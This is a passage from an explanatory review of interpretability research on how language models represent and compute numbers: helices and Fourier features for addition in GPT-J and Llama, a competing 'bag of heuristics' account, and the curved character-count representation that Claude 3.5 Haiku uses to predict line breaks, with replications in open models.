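On the period-10 circle, 27 has the coordinates (−0.309, −0.951) and 15 has (−1, 0). The angle-addition identities give (0.309, 0.951) for 27 + 15, the point at 72 degrees.

Each term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which no linear map can do. If a layer added the two points instead, the result would point to 216 degrees, halfway between them, which is the position of 6. A nonlinear step would still have to double the angle to reach 432 degrees, which is in effect how the Pizza algorithm works. Adding the points also fails when they lie opposite each other, as 7 and 2 do on this circle, because they cancel out.

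Attention can supply the multiplication, since it scales information from one token by a weight that depends on another, and Zhong and colleagues identify this as the source of the products in their Clock network. An MLP can also approximate a product, for example through

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

because neurons with a curved response can approximate the squares.

The need for multiplication also affects how to interpret a successful probe. Suppose attention has copied the helices for a and b to the last token, but the model has not yet combined them. A regression probe can already read a + b perfectly, because it is a weighted sum of the two straight coordinates. The same kind of probe would have an R² of 0 for the wave cos(2π(a + b)/10) over all pairs of last digits, since neither digit alone predicts anything about it. Reading the size of a sum with a probe is therefore no evidence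 that the model has added the numbers, whereas reading the sum's period-10 wave is much better evidence that some nonlinear step has taken place.

### The four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b, in four stages. It first represents each number as a helix at that number's token. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copies both helices to the last token of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits for the answer.

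They used patching to find which components belong to which stage. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for 84 percent of the effect of all the heads. Eleven of these carry the helices for a and b, five carry the helix for the sum, and four carry a mixture.

The MLPs have larger effects on the answer. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for a + b approximates their outputs increasingly well, and these outputs affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, more of each MLP's output acts directly on the logits. At some layers, patching in a nine-function helix for a + b at the last token restored the answer better than patching in 27 principal components.

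The same pattern appears in individual neurons. About 1 percent of GPT-J's MLP neurons were enough for it to answer 80 percent of prompts correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these neurons with linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b, using only the helix's four periods for the periodic ones. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved about three-quarters of the performance.

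GPT-J's mistakes also fit the idea that it assembles answers from circles. Of the wrong numbers it gives, 45.7 percent are 10 too low and 27.9 percent are 10 too high. The model would make such errors if it read the last digit correctly but misjudged the rough size. A failure to carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common when the last digits required a carry. They suspect the errors arise in the final stage, which strongly promotes numbers 10 above and below the right answer.

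The central step, combining the helices for a and b into one for a + b, is the least certain part of the account. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this computation, and they hypothesize that it uses the angle-sum identities. The Pizza algorithm also ends with a point at the angle for a + b, so finding the input and output helices does not show which algorithm the model uses.

The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. Its activations for the number a fit the helix well, but at the last token the helix for a + b has less effect than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama may use additional algorithms, perhaps because it has gated MLPs, which multiply two weighted sums of the activation.

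### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic by combining a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each raise the logits of some plausible answers, rather than by using a single coherent algorithm. The researchers studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, on all four basic operations. Most of their detailed results come from Llama 3 8B, with numbers up to 1,000.

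They used patching to find the MLP neurons that most influenced the answer, and found that about 200 in each middle or late layer were enough for correct arithmetic. They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of inputs. One neuron was strongly active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to numbers with a particular remainder. An automatic procedure assigned 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one such type.

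Two experiments support the claim that these neurons produce the answers. In the first, removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit that type's rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and lowered it less on other problems. In the second, the researchers used a problem's numbers to predict which rules should apply to it and removed only the matching neurons. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every training stage they tested.

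Much of this evidence is compatible with a helix. If a neuron's input weights point towards the position of 2 on the period-10 circle, the neuron is most active for numbers ending in 2. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that the neuron reads from the helix. A neuron with weights on the straight coordinate and the period-100 circle can respond to a broad range of values.

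The accounts still differ on whether the neurons together carry out a systematic procedure. Neurons that evenly cover all the positions on a circle can add any two numbers on it, whereas a collection of separate rules may leave gaps. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that failed to respond to some of the problems their rule covers. But the problems that Llama got wrong had, on average, more relevant neurons than those it got right. Together, these neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less, and an imprecise rotation could fail in the same way.

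Both studies also relied on categories the researchers had chosen, periods in one and types of rule in the other. Roughly 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation, so even a complete account of addition would leave much of the model's arithmetic unexplained.

### Months on a circle, sums in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model computes with a circle that researchers had already found in it. Llama 3.1 8B represents the twelve months in a circle, so it could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway around it. The paper compares questions about months, weekdays and hours with ordinary addition.

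The researchers first located the computation with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a small subspace so that swapping the activations of two prompts within it changes the answer in a predicted way. For example, swapping in October in the subspace for the starting month should make the model answer as if the starting month were October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token, these swaps gave the predicted answer in 93 percent of tests for the starting month and 97.5 percent for the number of months to add. Just after this MLP, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but swapping the answer itself worked in 85 percent of tests. The computation happened at the same layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

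Probes found the circle of months at the token for the starting month, in layer after layer, rather than where a rotation would need it. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although information about the answer was there from layer 18.

To find out what layer 18 computes, Feucht and colleagues moved its result between tasks. When they patched the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the fourteenth month counting from January. When they instead patched the result for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. More than 60 percent of the patches in this second direction gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none produced a month. The extra 100 makes sense if the patch supplies mainly positions on the helix's circles, because 14 and 114 have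 the same position on every circle. The patches also distinguished 9 from 21, which a position on a circle of twelve months could not do, because both numbers correspond to September.

The model's errors are further evidence against rotation. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 percent when the answer fell in a later year. If the model were rotating around a circle, the step from December to January should be no harder than any other. Questions that cross into a later year also involve larger sums, which could explain some of the drop. But when the researchers patched from month questions that the model had got wrong, 63 percent of the patches still revealed the correct sum. In those cases, the model made its error later, when it converted the sum into a month.

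### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. They chose neurons whose outputs lay largely within the subspace for the answer to ordinary sums. These included nearly all the neurons that met the same criterion for months, weekdays or hours. The table shows the model's accuracy with these 28 neurons removed, and with all the other neurons in the layer's MLP removed instead.

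| Task | Unaltered | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None has a period of 7, 12 or 24, the natural cycles of the other tasks. Each group's activations repeat with its period as the sum increases, and its outputs lie on the Fourier feature with the same period. Together, these outputs add up to a point near the correct position on the group's circle. Two of the neurons deal with parity, and removing only these two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

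This also comes closer to isolating the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama's gated MLPs multiplies two weighted sums of the activation. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset, the number of hours to add. One neuron multiplies two signals, one for starting hours divisible by 5 and one for offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Alone, it looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but with the rest of its group it helps compute a sum modulo 5. But none of the neurons separates the two inputs this way on ordinary sums, so the exact products required by the angle-sum identities remain unconfirmed for those sums.

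The steering results are weaker than the removal results. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition problems to read the sum's Fourier features, then used the probes' directions to set a different sum in questions about months. On average, the model's answer moved to the intended month, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, the intervention largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". For this reason, Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

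The results for weekdays also depend on how the researchers numbered the days. Patching between tasks worked best when they counted Monday as 5, while steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and say they do not understand how the model numbers weekdays. Removing the 28 neurons doesn't depend on any numbering, so it is better evidence that the model uses them for weekdays.

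The months lie on a circle that a probe reads reliably, but the model does this addition with other circles, in another layer and at another token. An analyst who inferred the algorithm from the circle of months would have got it wrong. Karkada and colleagues' theory helps to explain this, since word statistics can arrange months in a circle whether or not any later layer rotates around it. The model may still use the circle for something else. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns August into 8 or 14 into February, and they did not test questions about counting backwards or the distance between two months.

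### A model that writes one digit at a time

The models discussed so far each have a single token for every number in these sums. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B-it, which writes numbers digit by digit. They used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace that controls the model's answers to additions and subtractions with numbers up to 99. The 11 directions in this subspace that best matched Fourier features recovered only 23 percent of the subspace's effect, compared with 84 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

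The form of the output may partly explain the difference. Nine of Gemma's 22 dimensions distinguish the ten digits it could write next. The other 13 have almost no effect on that digit but still contain the number, so Gemma computes more of the answer than the digit it is about to write. When two answers shared a first digit, swapping the number within these 13 dimensions left the first digit unchanged and changed the second to match the swapped-in number in 77.6 percent of cases.

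Juan and colleagues also found that a subspace fitted to problems in text did not transfer well to the same problems in images, and vice versa. Reusing it directly recovered 53 percent of the effect on average, which rose to 91 percent after they rotated and rescaled the changes in activation to match. A linear probe fitted to numbers in text could therefore fail on images even though the model arranges the numbers in nearly the same shape.

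They took these measurements in layer 43 of 48, close to the output, so Gemma may still add with Fourier features in earlier layers.

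## Character counts in line-breaking

A model that decides where to end a line has to compute the character count itself, whereas the numbers in an addition problem appear in the prompt as tokens. Gurnee and colleagues traced this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the token embeddings to the predicted line break. They had first looked for the computation with linear probes and made little progress, although a linear probe later read the count almost perfectly.

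### The quantities in the aluminum prompt

The prompt describes engineers choosing a chemical element, and its last line stops at "also called", after 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum" in one version, where the element has atomic number 13, and "tin" in another, where it has atomic number 50. The two versions are equally long, but only "tin" fits on the line, so the model should predict a newline, the token that ends a line, before "aluminum".

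The prompt does not state a limit, so it has to be inferred from the earlier lines. The limit must be at least the length of each line, but less than that line's length with the next word added. The first line has 49 characters and would have had 53 with the next word, "the", so the limit is between 49 and 52. Adding "aluminum" and its full stop would make the last line exactly 52 characters, which fits only if the limit is 52. A newline is therefore likely but not certain, and Haiku gives it a probability of 0.79.

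| Quantity | Value in the prompt | Where Haiku represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | 42 | At each token in the line, from the first layers |
| Line width | About 50 | At the newline tokens |
| Characters remaining | About 8 | At the current token, from about a third of the way through the layers |
| Length of the next word | 10, with its space and full stop | At the current token, in late layers |

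Gurnee and colleagues found these quantities using an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features are active on a single prompt and how strongly they excite or inhibit one another. The features are directions from a sparse dictionary of 10 million. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the current position and the width of the previous line feed into features for the distance from the limit. These combine with a feature for the planned word, "aluminum", to activate features that predict a newline.

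A graph covers only one prompt. To study the quantities more generally, the researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### A high R² on a twisted curve

The 150 centroids spread over six directions, but a regression probe still reads the character count with an R² of 0.985, as the span rule allows. The centroids follow a helix-like path in the first three directions and twist in a more complicated way in the other three. The weights of the 150-way classification probe also spread over several directions, and six capture 82 percent of their variance.

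The dictionary features divide the same curve into overlapping stretches. On the word "called", two features are active, one responding to counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to counts of about 45 to 65. To find the rest, Gurnee and colleagues averaged every feature's activity at each count and looked for averages that varied widely and rose and fell smoothly. They found ten such features. The stretches widen towards the end of the line, so the features distinguish counts less finely there. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, and their relative strengths give the position between them. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the averages followed the centroids closely, with slight kinks near the features' own directions.

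Dictionaries of three different sizes divided the curve in nearly the same way, so the stretches do not seem to be specific to one dictionary. Some features depend on more than the count. Of three that respond to counts of about 20 to 45, one is active at every line width, one mainly in wide lines and one mainly near the line's limit.

### An error of five characters

With a limit of 50 characters, "tin" fits with three to spare and "aluminum" is two too long. The probes' typical error of about five characters is larger than either margin. If the errors were normally distributed, a decision based on a probe's estimate would be wrong about 27 percent of the time for "tin" and 34 percent for "aluminum". The same error would hardly matter with 60 characters remaining, since almost any word would fit.

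Haiku's count may well be more precise than the probes' estimates by the time it predicts whether the line will break. The probes' error of five is an average over all counts, and the features are narrower early in the line, which suggests a smaller error at 42 characters than at 140. The probes also read the activations after layer 1, and the representation of the count becomes more precise over the next few layers. Still, Gurnee and colleagues interpret the error as real noise in the early count, because the features' ranges are wide too.

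### From token lengths to a count

The character count begins with the lengths of individual tokens. For each length from 1 to 14 characters, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all tokens of that length. These averages lay roughly on a circle with an extra ripple, and three directions captured 70 percent of their variance.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Michaud described testing a single direction for token length in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model that also predicts line breaks. Removing that direction from the embeddings, or adding more of it, had little or no effect on the predicted breaks. Michaud suggested that several directions might represent length.

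An attention head could in principle add up the lengths by itself. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple construction in which the head gives each token since the last newline the same small weight α, and gives the newline whatever weight is left. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes a vector in one fixed direction d, with a length equal to its number of characters. If the tokens have lengths ℓ₁ to ℓ_j, the output is

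α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_j) d = α × (character count) × d

This is a straight code, in which the representation moves outward along a ray as the count grows. It works only for lines of up to 1/α tokens, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. With α = 0.1, for example, the newline has no weight left after ten tokens.

Haiku's heads also attend to the newline, but each does so for a different part of the line. One head in layer 0, the first layer, attends almost entirely to the newline for about the first four tokens. Its output then supports counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80, which makes sense for a line that has just begun. Later in the line, the head spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Once it gives the newline no weight, the line must be at least about eight tokens long. The head's output then supports counts around 40, which matches eight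 tokens of about five characters each.

The head then adjusts this rough estimate, which is based on the number of tokens, for the lengths of the tokens it attends to. If they have fewer than four characters, it raises support for counts of 10 to 35 and lowers it for counts above 40. If they have five or more, it does the reverse.

Once the head stops attending to the newline, its output no longer grows with the length of the line, so it can't distinguish a count of 60 from a count of 120. Other heads stop attending to the newline later in the line, and their outputs distinguish those counts. Gurnee and colleagues found that the output of each layer-0 head lies almost along a ray, and that the sum of these outputs traces a curve.

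Heads whose outputs each move in a straight line can add up to a bent path. Suppose, as a simplified case, that one head's output grows along one direction as the count goes from 0 to 20, then stops growing. A second head's output grows along a perpendicular direction as the count goes from 20 to 40. The sum moves along the first direction, turns a corner at 20 and moves along the second. If the two ranges overlap, the corner becomes a smooth bend. With five heads in different directions, the path can twist through several dimensions.

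No single head in layer 0 could produce this curve, because a head's output is a weighted average of its inputs after a linear map, and the token embeddings don't contain a curved representation of line position. The heads in layer 1 receive the first estimate of the count along with the token lengths. Their individual outputs are already curved, and the sum of these outputs gives a sharper estimate.

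The researchers measured how much of the count these heads supply by projecting their outputs onto the 150 classification probes and taking the highest-scoring count as the prediction. Five layer-0 heads gave an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers gave 0.97. These scores are not directly comparable with the regression probe's 0.985, which comes from a different readout of the whole activation. The researchers left out the MLPs because attention affected the count about four times as much, so the MLPs' smaller contribution remains unexplained.

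### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the line width at the newline tokens, where separate features respond to the number of characters between consecutive newlines. The model seems to compute this number much as it computes the current line's character count, though with partly different heads. A head that normally attends to the previous newline has to work differently when the current token is a newline. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest, or an average that gives recent lines more weight.

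*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined one of the line-width heads on a broad range of text and found two behaviours unrelated to line-breaking. When the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also connects the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Removing the whole head would be a poor test of its role in line-breaking, because it could also disturb how the model processes years and long words.

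To compute how many characters remain, the model has to compare the character count at the current token with the line width at an earlier one. An attention head can do this through its queries and keys. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for the line width, to match those for the count. They then passed both sets of probe weights through a head's query and key maps to see which counts and widths the head would match.

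Before these maps, the probes for a count and a width were most similar when the two numbers were equal, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After the maps of what the researchers call a boundary head, similarity peaked near 1, when the count was slightly smaller than the width. The head's maps rotated the two curves into alignment, with a small offset. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

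A single circle is enough to show how this works. Let i be the count, k the width, P the number of characters in a full turn and ε the offset. If the head rotates one circle by the angle for ε, its score is proportional to

cos(2π(i − k + ε)/P)

The score peaks when i = k − ε. With an offset of 8, a count of 42 matches a width of 50, and a count of 92 matches a width of 100. The head therefore attends to the newline when about eight characters remain, whatever the line width. The model's curves combine several waves, which makes the peak narrower. Ringing adds weaker peaks at other distances, but the softmax, which converts scores into attention weights, largely suppresses them.

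If each number lay along a single direction, the score would instead be proportional to i × k. A count of 42 in a line of 50 would score 2,100 with eight characters left, while a count of 60 in a line of 150 would score 9,000 even though 90 characters are left.

This rules out one coordinate for each number, but it doesn't show that the code must be curved. A straight code with one constant coordinate added could also track the distance from the limit. If the query were (i, 1) and the key were (1, −k), their dot product would be i − k. But this score would keep rising past the limit, whereas a boundary head's score peaks at a particular distance. Resolution would also still be a problem for a straight code, for the reasons given in the capacity argument.

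### Several heads with different offsets

A score that peaks at one distance is ambiguous on its own, because the head can attend equally strongly at one distance below the peak and another above it. One boundary head produces similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. If the model relied on this head alone, it couldn't distinguish a line with room for one short word from a line with room for three.

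Haiku uses three such heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. The first head, which gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, changes its output most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. In the aluminum prompt, about eight characters remain, which is in the range where the outputs of the first and third heads change most.

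Each boundary head's output is almost one-dimensional, but the outputs sum to a curve in two dimensions, with the values for different distances spread evenly along it. The counting heads in layer 0 build their curve in the same way. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that others must exist to supply the curvature, and then found them. Similar sets of about three heads appear in several other layers. Luger and colleagues add that each line-breaking head is interpretable on its own, even though the heads solve the task only together.

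The heads' weights produce the rotation, so it does not depend on any one prompt. The rotation is the best evidence in the study that the model uses the curve's shape. A regression probe's output does not indicate that a head can rotate one curve to match another.

### Whether the next word fits

The features for distance from the limit do not depend on the next word. Later in the model, other features combine this distance with the likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues found "break predictor" features, which are active only when the likely next word is too long for the remaining space, and features that suppress the newline when the word only just fits. A break predictor is the most influential feature in the graph for the aluminum prompt, and its two largest inputs are the feature for "aluminum" and one for the approaching limit.

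To see how the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next token, the researchers averaged its activations about 90 percent of the way through the layers for each value of each number, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular directions and were only moderately curved.

This arrangement makes the decision easy to read. Let u_i be the average for i characters remaining and v_j the average for a next token of length j. The token fits when i − j is zero or more. A set of weights w gives the sum of the two averages the score

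w·(u_i + v_j) = w·u_i + w·v_j

The u's and v's occupy different directions, so one set of weights can make the first term rise with i and the second fall with j. The score then changes sign near i = j, and a single plane separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't. If the two numbers shared one direction, the weights could not make the score rise with one and fall with the other.

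The researchers took the separating plane from these averages and applied it, in three dimensions, to real text. It predicted the true line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen place with a break scores higher than a randomly chosen place without one, so guessing would give 0.5. Some of the errors come from the simple classifier, and some from Haiku's mistakes about what comes next. The averages used the length of the true next token, as if Haiku always predicted it correctly.

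A linear readout works here even though the decision depends on a count that the early layers represent along a strongly curved path. By this point the model has already compared the count with the width, and the smaller range reduces the need for curvature. A linear probe's success near the output is therefore weak evidence of the count's shape in the early layers.

The plane is unlikely to be the whole mechanism. Many words take more than one token, and the length of the next token doesn't determine whether such a word fits. Gurnee and colleagues say that another step must handle these words, but they could not identify it. They also considered a more general method, in which the model would give the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit. When they removed the newlines from a prompt, Haiku's probabilities at the end of a line were quite different from the original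 ones, so the model does not seem to work this way.

### Removing and replacing the count

The researchers tested the count's role by removing its subspace from the activations in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace of the same dimension.

Removing a subspace also removes anything else the model stores there. Gurnee and colleagues agree that this is a problem in general but think it is less serious for the character count. Nearly every token has a position in a line, so the count is almost always active and other features are less likely to share its directions.

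A more precise test, the centroid swap in the aluminum prompt, changes the count from 42 to another value, c, rather than removing it. The researchers swapped the centroids in three adjacent early layers, at the last two tokens. The second-to-last token, "also", ends six characters before "called", so they gave it a count of c − 6 to keep the two consistent. As they varied c, the model's prediction switched between the newline and the word, even when they restricted the swap to the six-dimensional subspace.

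They repeated both tests on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining. As before, removing the subspace mainly harmed newline prediction, and replacing the value in the aluminum prompt controlled whether the model broke the line. The model should break the line when fewer than ten characters remain.

These tests are good evidence that Haiku uses the information in the two subspaces, though all the replacements involve one prompt. They are weaker evidence about the curve, because swapping one centroid for another also changes the activation's position along the regression probe's direction, and the researchers did not report the effect of changing only that position. The main evidence for the curve comes from the boundary heads.

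### Strings that disrupt the count

Gurnee and colleagues found that some counting heads behave differently in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. These heads normally attend from one newline to the previous newline, but in diffs they attend to the string "@@" instead. Diffs use this string as a delimiter, so it can be a sensible place to start counting.

The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths. As they had predicted, the heads divided their attention between the newline and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

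They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately from 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. Strings made of a repeated character did not lower it more than others. A few strings had a much larger effect, and most of these looked like code or delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more attention away from the newlines also tended to lower the probability more.

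This correlation could also arise because a string that looks like code makes the model expect a different kind of text, with different line breaks, even if its count remains correct. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers asked Haiku directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, and inserting "@@" into one of them made the model misjudge it as the shorter. When the text after the "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as the shorter. Both results are what one would expect if the model started counting at the "@@".

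### Why the first probes failed

Gurnee and colleagues began the project with only probes and patching, partly to test whether they needed dictionary features. They report that they didn't know what to look for, where to look or what form it would take. Of these three problems, only their mistake about the form involved curvature.

They did not know which quantity to probe for because they had not yet separated the character count from the line width, and some of their probes had targets that blended the two. A poorly chosen target can give a probe a low score even when the model represents each quantity linearly. Suppose the activation at the current token contains the exact count along one direction but nothing about the width. For the range of widths in their dataset, with counts spread evenly along each line, a regression probe for the count would have an R² of 1, but one for the characters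 remaining would have an R² of only about 0.07.

The researchers also looked for the line width at the wrong tokens, because they had not expected the model to represent it only at the newlines. A probe on an ordinary word would do poorly at reading a width stored elsewhere, and a more flexible probe would not help.

They started with one-dimensional regression probes, which assume that the model represents each quantity along a single direction. A probe of this kind later read the character count with an R² of 0.985, so curvature did not make the count unreadable. But the probe would have missed the other directions that a boundary head needs for its rotation. Patching along one direction would also have left the others unchanged, so the edited activation would not have matched any real count.

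The researchers did not rerun the early experiments correcting one mistake at a time, so how much each mistake contributed is unknown. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that linear probes fail on curves, and better evidence that a low score can come from the choice of target or token.

Dictionary features helped because they did not require a target in advance. The attribution graph showed that the newline prediction drew on features at the previous newline, but it did not explain why the model attended there. For this, the team used a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had developed. It writes the activations at the current and earlier tokens as sums of features. A head's attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, in which each pair contributes

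(activity of feature a) × (activity of feature b) × (v_aᵀ W v_b)

Here a is a feature at the current token and b is a feature at the earlier one, with directions v_a and v_b. W combines the head's query and key maps. Further terms account for biases and reconstruction error. On the aluminum prompt, the largest contribution came from pairing a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 characters with a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. Several neighbouring features were often active at once with different strengths, which suggested to the researchers that the features were pieces of a curve.

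The method explains a head's score for one earlier token at a time. Kamath and colleagues point out that the head's attention to that token also depends on its scores for all the other tokens, because the attention weights add up to a fixed total. The method therefore can't fully explain why a head attends to a newline rather than to another token.

The researchers found dozens of features related to newlines or wrapped text, but they could not tell how the features differed by reading the passages that activated them. The differences became clear only when the researchers measured the features on text they had wrapped themselves, so they knew every character count and line width. They still think they probably could not have reached such a clear account without the features.

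### Costs and open questions

The dictionary features alone give a correct but complicated description, in which one count becomes ten features and one rotation becomes many interactions between pairs of features. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". Using the curve reduces it, but finding the curve took the researchers a lot of time and required a quantity that they could name, measure in any text and vary at will. They expect the approach to be much harder for concepts without an obvious scale, and describe their result more as an existence proof than as a general recipe.

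The researchers did not study how Haiku represents uncertainty about its count, how it adapts when the width changes within a document, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are plausible. They also left out special cases such as Markdown links. They relied on the features alone for the steps that depend on meaning, such as working out that the element is aluminum, and have no geometric account of those steps.

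The researchers chose line-breaking partly because it is common in training text and the model does it well, and they suspect this is why the curves and attention heads were so clear. The structure may be less clear for a quantity that a model needs less often or computes less reliably.

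## Whether the result holds in other models and for other counts and positions

The line-breaking study by Gurnee and colleagues covered only Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. Other researchers have since looked for the character-count curve in open models, and for similar curves in quantities such as bracket depth and table position. The character count forms an ordered curve in several model families, although linear probes read it less precisely there than in Haiku. Results for the other quantities are mixed, and some tests could not have detected a curve even if the model had one.

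### Line-breaking in open models

The broadest attempt to replicate the result is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), an informal web write-up by Sinii and Balagansky. A month earlier, Sinii plotted the curve for Llama 3.1 8B in an unfinished draft, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which has placeholder text instead of findings. The two documents therefore count as one replication.

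Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last newline. They fitted a regression probe at every layer. In the table, newline accuracy is the share of true line ends at which the model's top prediction contained a newline. For Gemma-3 and GPT-2, the table gives the range across all sizes tested.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Layer | Centroid variance in three components |
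|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. GPT-2-XL predicted 19.7 percent of the line ends, while Pythia-410m, about a quarter of its size, predicted 63.8 percent. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training text matters more, especially how much wrapped text it contains, but they did not test this. Their accuracy measure also doesn't count false alarms, so predicting newlines too often wouldn't lower a model's score.

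Probe scores poorly predict how well a model breaks lines. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but little more than half its accuracy. Gemma-3-4B has an R² below 0.5 but, like every other Gemma-3 model, predicted at least 63.9 percent of the line ends.

All the scores are well below the 0.985 that Gurnee and colleagues obtained in Haiku. For counts spread evenly over the line, an R² of 0.868 corresponds to a typical error of about 16 characters and 0.791 to about 20, compared with 5 in Haiku. The best layer also comes later in the open models. None had its best score in the first two layers, whereas the probe in Haiku did well after layer 1.

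If all the text is wrapped at one width, a probe's label is ambiguous. On lines of 150 characters, the number of characters so far and the number remaining always add up to about 150, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by wrapping their text at many widths.

### One turn of a helix

In the stronger models, the centroids follow a smooth path in order of the count, and the write-up describes this path as a helix. T-Tech measured each centroid's angle in the plane of the first two principal components and fitted a straight line to the angles. The fitted periods were 154.7 characters for Llama 3.1 8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B.

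Llama's angle grows by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, or about 290 degrees over the whole line. This is less than a full turn, so the data contain no repetition from which to measure a period. The periods above therefore do not mean that the code repeats in the way the period-10 circle for digits does.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested longer lines in Llama 3.1 8B. An ideal helix with a period of 155 fitted the activations with an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. The path did not turn a second time in the three dimensions they examined, so the period of 155 reflects the range of counts in the data more than it reflects the model.

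The write-up also reports that the helix turns clockwise in some models and counterclockwise in others. This difference is meaningless, because the sign of each principal component is arbitrary and flipping one sign reverses the rotation.

The open models differ more substantially from the original result in the number of dimensions. Three components capture 94 to 98 percent of the centroid variance in every open model except GPT-2, whereas it takes six in Haiku to reach 95 percent. The fourth to sixth components, which contain further twists of the curve in Haiku, are less orderly in the open models. The open models may use a simpler encoding, which would be consistent with their less precise probes, but nobody has measured both kinds of model on the same text.

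The sparse-autoencoder features agree better with the original. Many of those that vary most with the count are active on one stretch of the line; one Llama feature, for example, peaks near 62 characters. The peaks of the top 20 cover almost the whole line. Sinii and Balagansky add that automatically generated descriptions of these features often miss their connection to line position.

### Whether open models use the curve

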